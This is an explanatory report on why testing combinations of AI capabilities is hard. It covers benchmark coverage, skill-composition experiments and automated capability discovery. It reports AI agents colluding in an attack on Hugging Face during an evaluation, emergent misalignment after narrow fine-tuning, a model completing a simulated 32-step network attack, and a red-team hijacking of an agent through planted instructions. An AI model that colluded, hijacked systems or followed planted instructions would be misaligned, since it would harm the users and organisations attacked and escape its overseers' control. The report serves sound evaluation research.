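The same arithmetic applies when a task needs two skills. R1, N and R2, the invented models from the discussion of the EU Code, differ in hacking skill and autonomy. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, of which 16 need hacking skill and 16 need the ability to keep a long plan on course. R1 succeeds at 99% of the hacking steps but only 85% of the planning steps, and R2's rates are reversed. R1 and R2 each complete the attack about 6% of the time (0.99¹⁶ × 0.85¹⁶). N, which succeeds at 99% of both kinds of step, completes it 72% of the time.

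Better scaffolding can produce the same jump without any change to the model. Suppose the scaffolding detects each failed step and lets the model try once more. If the second attempt is independent of the first, a model that fails 10% of the time will fail both attempts only 1% of the time. Its reliability per step rises from 90% to 99%, and its chance of completing the task from 3% to 72%. This assumes a failed step does no lasting damage, but on a real network, a clumsy attempt might alert the defenders.

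The formula assumes that steps are independent, which is rarely true. If all the steps succeeded or failed together, a model with 90% reliability per step would complete the task 90% of the time. Steps also differ in difficulty, and a model that can't do one essential step will never finish, however high its average reliability. Agents that notice and repair their own errors do better than the formula predicts. This may partly explain why milestone-based estimates were too low on many realistic tasks in the research listed by MATS.

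### Counting the combinations

Each of the 14 capabilities listed in the EU Code can be paired with any of the other 13, and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice:

14 × 13 / 2 = 91 pairs

14 × 13 × 12 / 6 = 364 triples

2¹⁴ = 16,384 subsets of any size

The last figure includes the empty set and the 14 single capabilities, so 16,369 subsets contain at least two.

Suppose a developer wants to rule out a success rate of 1% or more for every combination, with a chance of no more than 5% of wrongly clearing any of them. With the Bonferroni correction for m combinations, the number of clean trials that each one needs, n, is the smallest whole number for which

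0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05/m

For the 91 pairs, 0.05/91 is about 0.00055. Dividing ln 0.00055 by ln 0.99 gives just under 747, so each pair needs 747 clean trials, and all 91 together need 67,977. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| What the developer tests | Number | Clean trials for each | Total trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single capabilities | 14 | 561 | 7,854 |
| Pairs | 91 | 747 | 67,977 |
| Triples | 364 | 885 | 322,140 |
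| All combinations of two or more | 16,369 | 1,264 | about 20.7 million |

Most of this growth comes from the number of combinations rather than the correction. Without the correction, each pair would still need 299 clean trials, or about 27,000 for all the pairs, and the triples would need about 109,000.

Designing the tasks may be a bigger obstacle than computing time, because testers can run many copies of a model at once. A test of the pair "persuasion and control of physical systems" needs a task that a model can complete only with both, and a way to grade the result safely. Designing and checking one such task for each of the 364 triples would be a large research programme. Each category also covers many separate skills. Offensive cyber capability, for example, includes both finding a security hole and staying hidden after a break-in.

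Testers can try to save work by using large tasks that need many capabilities at once. These tasks are good for finding dangerous combinations, but failure on them is weak evidence that smaller combinations are absent. A task that needs five capabilities contains ten pairs and ten triples. If a model succeeds, testers learn that it can use all five together, but they learn much less from a failure, because the model may have lacked only one of the five. For example, a model that fails a test of hacking, autonomy and persuasion because it can't persuade anyone may still be able to run an attack that needs only hacking and autonomy.

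Many of the 16,369 combinations are also irrelevant to any plausible harm, so a sensible developer won't test them all. It can ask experts which combinations an attack would need, as Google DeepMind does for its Critical Capability Levels. This can reduce thousands of combinations to a few dozen, but those few dozen cover only the paths to harm that the experts foresee.

### Six tests for ten switches

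Software engineers face a similar problem when a program has many settings. Ten settings that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations. In pairwise testing, engineers choose a small set of tests in which every pair of settings appears in all four possible ways: both on, both off, and each one on while the other is off. Ten settings make 45 pairs, and six tests are enough to cover all 180 of these arrangements.

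The table applies the method to an AI agent with ten tools and other affordances that testers can switch on or off.

| Test | What is switched on |
|---|---|
| 1 | All ten |
| 2 | Web search, email, code execution, file access |
| 3 | Web search, memory, payments, calendar |
| 4 | Email, memory, image input, database |
| 5 | Code execution, payments, image input, second model |
| 6 | File access, calendar, database, second model |

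Test 1 covers every case in which two items are both on. In tests 2 to 6, each item is on exactly twice, and no two items are on in the same two tests. Email, for instance, is on in tests 2 and 4, and payments in tests 3 and 5. So for any two items, at least one test has only the first on, and at least one has only the second on. One or both items are on in at most four of these five tests, so both are off in at least one.

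Pairwise testing can find most faults with few tests if most faults depend on no more than two settings. If a fault depends on three, six tests can't cover every arrangement of those settings. Ten on/off settings form 120 triples with eight arrangements each, or 960 in all. Each test covers one arrangement per triple, so six tests cover at most 720.

The method transfers only partly to AI, because testers can set a model's inputs, tools and permissions but not the capabilities it acquired in training. For example, they can't turn off a model's autonomy to test its hacking skill alone. They could compare several models with different strengths, but those models would differ in many other ways too. They could also train one skill out of a copy of the model, but this may damage other skills and may only hide the one they wanted to remove.

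Even when testers enable two tools, the agent may not use them together. An agent with email and payments, for example, may complete the task with email alone. The chart of tests would then show the pair as covered, although no run had combined them. Testers have to read the records of each run to see which tools the agent used together, and they need tasks that give it a reason to combine them.

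One run of each test may also be enough for an ordinary program, because the same settings and input usually give the same result. A language model's output varies, so testers have to repeat each test. To rule out a 1% success rate on one task under all six arrangements, with the Bonferroni correction, they need 477 trials of each without a success, or about 2,900 in total. Testing all 1,024 arrangements would take far more trials, so pairwise testing is still useful for tools and permissions.

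Test 1 switches on every tool, so every dangerous combination is present, but it can still miss a dangerous capability because more tools don't always make an agent more effective. For example, an agent with web search may copy a poor answer that it would have worked out correctly by running code. The other five tests are useful because removing a tool, such as search, can reveal the capability.

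### What public benchmarks cover

The number of possible combinations would matter less if existing tests covered the most dangerous ones. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured how well six public benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities in the EU Code. It used a list of 13 capabilities, rather than the 14 counted above, and nine propensities, such as a tendency to invent facts.

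They first reviewed which benchmarks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google mention in their public documents. From these they chose five that seemed relevant to the Code and added Humanity's Last Exam as an example of a newer test. The six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions. More than half came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 30% from BBQ, a test of social bias.

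There were too many questions to label by hand, so Prandi and colleagues used a language model. Experts first labelled 597 sample questions with every capability and propensity each question tested. The researchers then had three models label the sample, and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the experts' labels most closely. It scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then used it to label the full collection.

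| Capability | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Processing several kinds of data, such as text and images | 9,502 |
| Long-term planning | 851 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Controlling physical systems | 277 |
| Using tools, including computers | 191 |
| Learning new tasks | 169 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
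| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication, self-improvement or changing its own implementation | 0 |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 |

The largest figure is misleading because most of the questions on several kinds of data only describe a picture or diagram in words, so a model that can't process images could answer them. The questions covered propensities far better, but unevenly. More than 100,000 concerned the tendency to invent facts, partly because Prandi and colleagues counted wrong answers to ordinary exam questions as inventions. No question tested whether a model would collude with other AI systems.

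Prandi and colleagues also mapped the capabilities and propensities to the Code's four specified risks, based on how they might interact to cause each kind of harm. They then added up the questions on each risk's components. Cyber offence received 1,595 questions, or 0.8% of the total, and loss of control received 0.4%. But 1,353 of the cyber offence questions concern lawlessness, a tendency to suggest or assist illegal acts. Adding these to a few questions about hacking doesn't test whether a model can hack by itself.

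The published counts also show the maximum number of questions that could have tested each pair of capabilities. The 13 capabilities make 78 pairs. Three capabilities have no questions, so the 33 pairs that include any of them have none either. Another five pairs have none because they combine a model's reasoning about itself, for which all the questions come from the TruthfulQA benchmark, with a capability that TruthfulQA has no questions on. So at least 38 of the 78 pairs, almost half, have no coverage. At most four of the 194,955 questions could test both hacking and autonomy, the pair that made N dangerous.

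These results don't show that developers never test for such things. Prandi and colleagues examined general public benchmarks and left out developers' own tests of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking puzzles. They also left out some relevant public tests. Their review found that OpenAI and Anthropic use SecureBio, a biosecurity evaluation, but it wasn't among the six benchmarks they examined, which partly explains the low figure for biological and other weapons.

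The smallest counts are also uncertain. If only 17 questions in the whole collection concern such weapons, a sample of 597 would very probably contain none, so the agreement scores are little evidence of how well Gemini recognises such questions. If Gemini had missed thousands of them, though, the sample would probably have revealed this. Still, a developer that reported only good results on these six benchmarks would have almost no evidence about whether its model can work unsupervised, hack, or do both together.

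### Combinations spread over a conversation

Most questions in those benchmarks are single prompts, but a user can also assemble something harmful over several messages that each look harmless. Anthropic discussed this problem in a research paper of 13 November 2026, which Business Standard reported on. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for help on behalf of a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question seems reasonable, but the whole conversation shows that the user is preparing a romance scam against vulnerable people. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's warning that a model "that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth".

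An attacker's 32-step task succeeds only if every step does, but a single harmful reply makes a conversation unsafe, so longer conversations carry more risk. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, a 20-reply conversation has an 18% chance of containing at least one harmful reply (1 − 0.99²⁰). A test that uses only opening messages would measure only the 1% risk. If the risk per reply grows as the user escalates, such a test would also miss the most dangerous part of the conversation.

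The number of possible conversations also grows quickly. If a user chooses among ten kinds of message at each of five turns, there are 100,000 possible sequences, and a test of opening messages covers only the first ten choices. Anthropic has one AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers, rather than writing out every sequence in advance, so repeated conversations can develop differently. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point.

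Anthropic also criticised tests that count only refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score but fail a person in crisis who needed support and directions to human help. A model may also refuse to do something it is able to do, so its refusals are weak evidence that it is safe. A user who rephrases the request or divides it into parts may still get the answer.

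Automated graders can also miss harmful replies. Anthropic noted that an AI grader may rate a reply containing harmful information as safe because the reply also includes a warning. The company recommends checking such graders against human experts. A grader that sees one reply at a time may also miss the romance scam, because each reply can look harmless on its own.

Simulated users are an imperfect substitute for real ones. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) cites research in which replacing real users with simulated ones changed how often agents succeeded at their tasks. It lists several failures of simulated users, including being too helpful and revealing information too early. In a safety test, a simulated scammer who revealed the plan in the second message would probably get a refusal, and the testers would record no dangerous behavior, even though a more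 patient scammer could have gotten the system's help.

Testing combinations can also be dangerous, because an agent with internet access and no safeguards may do real damage during a test. Ryan reports that, after incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access and added real-time monitoring to the web-search tests that still need that access. These precautions make testing safer, but during the pause testers have fewer chances to see what a model can do when it combines its skills with internet access.

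## What experiments and incidents show about unforeseen combinations

Tests cover only a small share of the possible combinations of capabilities. This gap matters more if models can combine skills that nobody taught them to combine. Experiments show that they can, though often less reliably than their scores on the separate skills would suggest.

### A theory of combined skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, gave a mathematical reason to expect new combinations. They start from a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word of a text. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because a writer could have chosen several different words. The rest, called excess entropy, comes from what the model misunderstands. For one family of models, with N parameters (adjustable numbers) and D tokens of training text, the loss is roughly

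1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.61 is the unavoidable part of the loss. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, has an excess loss of about 0.25 due to misunderstanding. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, the total loss drops by only 7%, but the excess halves to about 0.12.

As a simplified example, suppose a model makes errors on 10% of short texts that each require four skills to understand. Two such texts together require up to eight skills, and the chance of an error on one or both is at most 20%. If a tenfold increase in scale halves the error rate, that chance falls to at most 10%, so the larger model handles eight skills at least as well as the smaller one handled four.

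Training data can't contain every combination of skills. With 10,000 basic skills, there are more than 400 trillion sets of four. A model that is competent at even a tenth of those sets must be competent at some that were not in its training data.

Arora and Goyal assume that ordinary text mixes skills at random and that simple multiple-choice questions can reveal a model's misunderstandings. They also don't define what it means to combine skills. Understanding two texts side by side is easier than using eight skills in one plan, so the theory needed an experimental test.

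### Randomly chosen skills

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models could combine skills. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and self-serving bias, and 100 topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each test, they picked k skills and a topic at random and asked a model for a short text on that topic that used all k skills. The text could have at most k − 1 sentences, so the model couldn't give each skill its own sentence. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

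The table gives the share of 100 random combinations on which a model earned full marks in at least one of three attempts. In the strictest version, the researchers removed the most common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the model mentioned by name.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, strictest version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
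| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

Yu and colleagues also estimated how many of GPT-4's successes were new. They put the average frequency of the less common skills at no more than 1.44%, the frequency of a topic at no more than 0.22%, and the size of a large public training collection at no more than 50 billion sentences. The expected number of passages that combine five given skills with a given topic is then at most

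0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07

At most 7% of the five-skill combinations could therefore have appeared in the collection, yet GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, so more than a third of its successes must have been on new combinations. For six skills, at most 0.1% could have appeared and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%, so almost all were new.

This estimate assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs. OpenAI also keeps GPT-4's training data secret. If that data were ten times as large as the public collection, the argument would still hold for six skills but not for five.

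Random sampling partly solves the problem of having too many combinations to test. The full list of skills and topics gives about 7.9 billion prompts that combine five skills with a topic. Testing 100 random prompts is enough to estimate the average success rate to within about nine percentage points, but it would almost certainly miss a rare dangerous combination.

### Where the ability to combine comes from

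A developer might argue that a model can't combine two skills because it learned them separately. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) tested a similar claim in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on short texts by GPT-4 in which the combinations used only literary and rhetorical skills. They then asked the model to combine other kinds of skills, such as logic and physical knowledge, which it had practised only one at a time.

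| Fine-tuning texts | 2 other skills | 3 other skills | 4 other skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 4% | 1% |
| Single skills | 43% | 5% | 1% |
| Single skills and pairs | 75% | 25% | 5% |
| Single skills, pairs and triples | 78% | 37% | 9% |

Training on single skills barely helped the model combine three, but training on combinations of literary devices helped it combine logical skills that it had never been trained to use together. The combinations in a model's training data therefore don't reliably show which combinations it can manage.

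In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The skills were functions that change a string of letters. After training on some combinations of two functions, a model could handle new pairs and longer chains. It also became better at combining skills in a different task, where it had learned only the individual skills. But a model rewarded only for using single functions mastered them and failed to combine them.

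Other experiments show that practising skills separately is not enough to combine them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to edit lists and other data structures. One group practised single operations, such as inserting a 4 into a list, while the other practised sequences in which each step depended on the last. Models that practised single operations often learned little about sequences, whereas those that practised sequences learned both. On the hardest tasks, which required merging the results of several branches, models trained only on single operations scored almost zero on larger problems, though they made hardly any errors on the individual steps.

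In mathematics, *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on separate techniques and found limited progress on problems that required both. The most extreme result comes from *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters performed every skill perfectly alone, but its median success rate on combinations was 0%, and no pair reached 10%.

Researchers disagree about how much practice a model needs at combining skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on combined problems helped only if the model had already seen worked examples of combinations, a result the paper describes as in tension with those of Yuan and colleagues. Once a model can combine skills a little, the ability spreads to other combinations, but unevenly. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on problems with two linked parts raised accuracy on three-part problems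 from 40% to 69% in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% in a 30-billion-parameter one. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that models working on a number puzzle could solve problems with unfamiliar structures but stayed weak on certain shapes.

*Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight commercial models on 300 tasks with two to ten linked steps, each requiring a different skill from the one before. For example, a model might have to derive a number and then use it to plan a schedule. The models were 4 to 10 percentage points less accurate when they used a skill in such a chain than when they used it in a single-skill task. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 75.0% to 70.7% and GPT-5.5 from 72.8% to 68.2%, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini fell from 29.9% to 19.9%. These figures are averages over steps, so they don't show how often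 a model completed a whole chain.

The loss also depended on which skills followed each other. Models did well on science questions by themselves, but science was among the hardest subjects to switch into or out of. Testers therefore can't reliably predict performance on a combination from the separate scores. Training can also make a model better at combining skills. A 4-billion-parameter model improved from 34% to 68% on the same benchmark after training that rewarded it for choosing the right skill at each step.

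Strong models from early 2026 kept most of their accuracy when they had to switch between skills, so a developer who wants to argue that a model can't combine two dangerous skills has to test the combination.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

A combination would be harder to foresee if it appeared suddenly as models grew. In 2022 Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did well. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from how the tasks were scored. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can show no progress for years and then a jump, even when partial credit would show steady improvement. Arora and Goyal write that experts now generally accept that performance on most tasks improves gradually, and prefer the term "slow emergence".

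If Wei and colleagues are right about a task, a developer can't predict from small models' failures when a larger one will succeed. Testers can predict this if Schaeffer and colleagues are right, provided they have a way to measure partial progress. But even if the ability improves steadily, small gains in reliability per step can cause a sudden rise in completed attacks.

### Narrow training with broad effects

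Training on one task can also change a model's tendencies in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, began to behave badly on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment.

Later experiments have reproduced it with other data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes one in which researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers to a general set of questions rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more honest. Its honesty score rose well above the original, but more than 20% of its answers to the general questions were still misaligned, so a developer who had checked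 only honesty would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, including methods that adjust only a tiny part of the model. Its size is less certain, because the paper cites research in which the measured rate changed substantially when different graders scored the same answers. The usual measurements also don't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability, and researchers still disagree about why fine-tuning on narrow data has such broad effects.

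Part of the explanation may lie in the original model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity that existed before the fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 27.7% of the time (95% interval, 21.3% to 34.6%). Fine-tuning with the pattern blocked produced no misaligned answers, and adding the pattern to a model that had not been fine-tuned made that model misaligned too. The result of zero came from 83 groups of related answers. If the answers within each group were completely dependent, the true rate could be as high as 3.6%, using the rule of three for a 95% upper bound.

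Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage from narrow fine-tuning varied from question to question. They could partly predict this variation from the internal activity that the questions produced in the model before the fine-tuning.

Emergent misalignment can combine an old capability with a new tendency to misuse it, which weakens the argument that a model is safe because it derives from a safe one. The fine-tuned model may be no better at hacking or biology than the original, so it could pass the EU Code's score comparison for a "similarly safe" model. The Code also covers known differences in propensities, but a provider who tested the model only on the new task wouldn't know about them. Google DeepMind's condition for reassessing a later version has a similar gap. It depends on new capabilities or better performance, so a model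 that has only become less trustworthy wouldn't meet it.

### A simulated attack with 32 steps

Hacking tests let us compare separate skills directly with a whole task. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that even its expert-level puzzles test skills in isolation, whereas real attacks link dozens of steps. It therefore built a simulation of a 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete.

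AISI reported its first results for Claude Mythos Preview in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of them. In April 2026 it became the first model to complete the whole simulation, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

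Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, noticed that the puzzle scores stayed broadly on their existing trend. Someone who followed only those scores would have seen ordinary progress in the month when a model first completed the full attack. More reassuringly, Bowley also calculated that a human expert would still have done the job more cheaply, quickly and reliably.

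In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time. Success on the second simulation makes luck a less likely explanation. If the steps were independent and equally hard, raising average reliability per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough to double the success rate. AISI concluded that a later checkpoint can change estimates of what leading models can do even when no company has released a new model. A safety category that covers every checkpoint under one product name could miss such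 a change.

### When strong parts do not make a whole

In biology, strong results on separate tests have so far overstated how much models help in practice. Leading models beat experts on several written tests of laboratory knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) examined whether such models would help beginners in a real laboratory.

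Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading language models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours, participants worked alone on tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

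The core tasks were completed by 4 people with language models (5.2%) and 5 with only the internet (6.6%). The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with language models either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

People with AI did better on some parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached that point. After the trial, the researchers combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

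Hong and colleagues suggest why models that scored well on tests helped users so little. Written tests usually contain precise questions by experts, but a beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. The users themselves lacked some of what was needed, and no test of the model alone could have shown this.

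The trial can't rule out that AI helps. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also worked on separate tasks instead of completing one continuous project, and they didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so the trial is a weak guide to whether someone could complete the whole process elsewhere.

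The models date from mid-2025, and more specialised biology tools have appeared since. The researchers had switched off the models' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), so the filters can't explain the low success rate. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and more skilled users might have got more help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

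The hacking and biology results can both be right. In AISI's simulation, the model carried out every step itself, and software can repeat a step quickly and with little effort. In the laboratory, a person had to turn the model's advice into work with living cells. To predict a harmful outcome from component scores, an evaluator has to include the people and equipment the outcome depends on.

### Which of these results were unforeseen

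AISI had identified the combination needed for the 32-step attack and built a test for it before any model could pass, though nobody could predict from the puzzle scores when a model would first succeed. Arora and Goyal predicted that models would produce new combinations of skills but could not say which ones.

Safety tests can omit dangers that experts have already identified. METR reported that in July 2026 about 700 AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI evaluation that was supposed to keep the agents isolated from one another. Experts had already named collusion between AI systems as a concern in the EU Code, yet Prandi and colleagues found no question about it in the six public benchmarks they examined. OpenAI may have tested for collusion privately, but those public benchmarks would not have revealed the risk.

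Emergent misalignment comes closest to an unknown unknown. By 2023 researchers knew that fine-tuning could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so testers had reason to check for that. They had much less reason to expect that fine-tuning on insecure code would change a model's answers about unrelated subjects. Since 2025, developers have no longer been able to treat the effect as unforeseen.

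A regulator can fairly ask why a developer skipped a test for a publicly listed danger, but in 2024 no regulator could have asked for a test of emergent misalignment by name. A tester could still have found it, without knowing what to look for, by asking every fine-tuned model a wide range of unrelated questions.

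## How evaluators search for capabilities nobody has listed

Asking a model many unrelated questions is a simple way to search without a list. Evaluators have developed more systematic methods, but very few widely available safety tests work this way.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts 210 safety benchmarks using the Rumsfeld matrix, a risk-management tool named after Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary who spoke of "known unknowns". The matrix divides risks into four groups by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them from data or verified failures.

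| Group | What belongs in it | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Verified risks that people already monitor, such as jailbreaks with fixed prompts | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Expected problems that people don't yet fully understand, such as new variants of known jailbreaks | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Problems that researchers have documented but safety testers overlook, such as errors on data unlike the training data | 5 |
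| Unknown unknowns | Behaviours that nobody foresaw and for which no data exist | 2 |

The third group is the easiest to fix, because somebody has already done the research. Collusion between AI systems arguably belonged in this group before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

One of the two benchmarks in the last group has language models write new test questions, and the other puts several models in a shared environment. Yu and colleagues credit such methods with revealing herd behaviour among models and abilities that decline as models get larger.

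The count is only two partly because a benchmark is a fixed set of questions, which can hardly cover behaviour its designers never thought of. Once someone writes a test for a new behaviour, that behaviour is no longer unknown. The count therefore doesn't show how much evaluators search for unlisted capabilities outside benchmarks. But a developer who relies on public benchmarks gets almost none of that searching, and may not notice, because only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) came with an explicit account of their blind spots.

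### Experts without a script

In open-ended red teaming, experts attack a system and follow up on anything odd, instead of checking for weaknesses on a list. They need access to the system, time and the right mix of knowledge. If they succeed, they produce a working example that the developer can reproduce and use to fix the weakness.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes a July 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. A team from CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards, found two new security holes but at first thought attackers couldn't use them because other protections blocked them. The team then combined the holes with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It let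 the attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

The team included specialists in both ordinary computer security and AI agents. Security specialists alone might well have recorded the two holes as harmless. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the released version, so the public was already using the product when the team found the holes.

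We can't tell from one success how often such teams succeed, so a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. A team with different training might have tried something else.

### One model invents tests for another

People are slow and expensive, so some researchers have a language model do the exploring. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) call one model the scientist and the model under test the subject. The two can be copies of the same model. Each round has four steps:

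1. The scientist receives a random selection of earlier tasks from an archive, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
2. It writes a new family of tasks as a short computer program, with instructions and a way to score the answers. It checks the program for errors and adjusts the difficulty to how well the subject does.
3. It compares the new family with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
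4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. The system records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and a failure if it consistently fails, and adds the tasks to the archive.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new task families in 25 broad groups, for about 10 cents per task. The tasks ranged from legal interpretation to a riddle with 17 clues, which GPT-4o solved.

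Lu and colleagues also measured how reliable these findings were. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, so about 100 of the 1,330 were probably faulty. The automatic scores agreed fairly well with the reviewers' judgements, with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines the share of reported successes that are real with the share of real successes that are detected, and a perfect score is 1. The automatic judge passed wrong answers more often than it failed right ones, and it agreed least with people on the hardest tasks. This is a serious weakness in a search for new capabilities, because surprising successes are most likely on hard tasks.

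Two of the examples that Lu and colleagues highlight are doubtful. They count one as a surprising success in spatial reasoning. GPT-4o had to work out a solid object from its front, side and top views, and it described a pyramid 3 units high with a total height of 5, which is contradictory. They count the other as a surprising failure to follow simple instructions in order. GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each word and then replace "dog" with "cat", and it left "Dog" in place. But by the third step the sentence no longer contained a lower-case "dog", so the answer was correct on a literal reading. A developer would need people to check the most striking findings before acting on them.

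The method was also limited to single-turn text exchanges without internet access, so it couldn't have revealed that a model can break into a network and keep working there for days. The results depended on which model acted as scientist. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented the tasks for GPT-4o, the same number of rounds produced 2,873 new families in 46 groups, many of them more abstract or creative. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest using several scientist models, and they recommend the method as an addition to existing safety tests.

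### Predicting results on tests nobody has run

A capability profile could save some of this work. It records how well a model handles different demands, such as planning or knowledge of chemistry. Suppose a model manages planning tasks up to level 4 but chemistry tasks only up to level 2. If a new task needs level 3 planning and level 4 chemistry, evaluators can predict without running the test that the model will fail.

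Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, built a system called ACE that makes such predictions more simply. ACE relies on the assumption that a model will perform similarly on capabilities with similar descriptions, and it doesn't measure what each task demands.

A scientist model first divides a subject such as mathematics into areas and capabilities, and writes tasks for each. Software then turns the description of each capability into a point on a map, so that "linear equations" lies near "factoring expressions". ACE tests a few capabilities and uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method for filling in values between measured points, to estimate the rest. With one exactly measured capability, the calculation is

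predicted difference from the average = ρ × measured difference from the average

remaining uncertainty = √(1 − ρ²) × original uncertainty

Here ρ is the correlation the method assumes between two capabilities, and it shrinks with their distance on the map. Suppose a model scores 30 points below average on one capability. For a close neighbour with ρ = 0.8, the prediction is 24 points below average, with 60% of the original uncertainty. For a distant capability with ρ = 0.1, it is 3 points below average, and almost all the uncertainty remains. ACE next tests either the capability with the greatest uncertainty or the one whose result should most reduce uncertainty across the whole map.

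Afkanpour and colleagues tried this on 78 mathematical capabilities in 10 areas, with 8,529 tasks. Even the strongest models differed by area. OpenAI's o3-mini did slightly better in geometry and statistics, for example, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in linear algebra.

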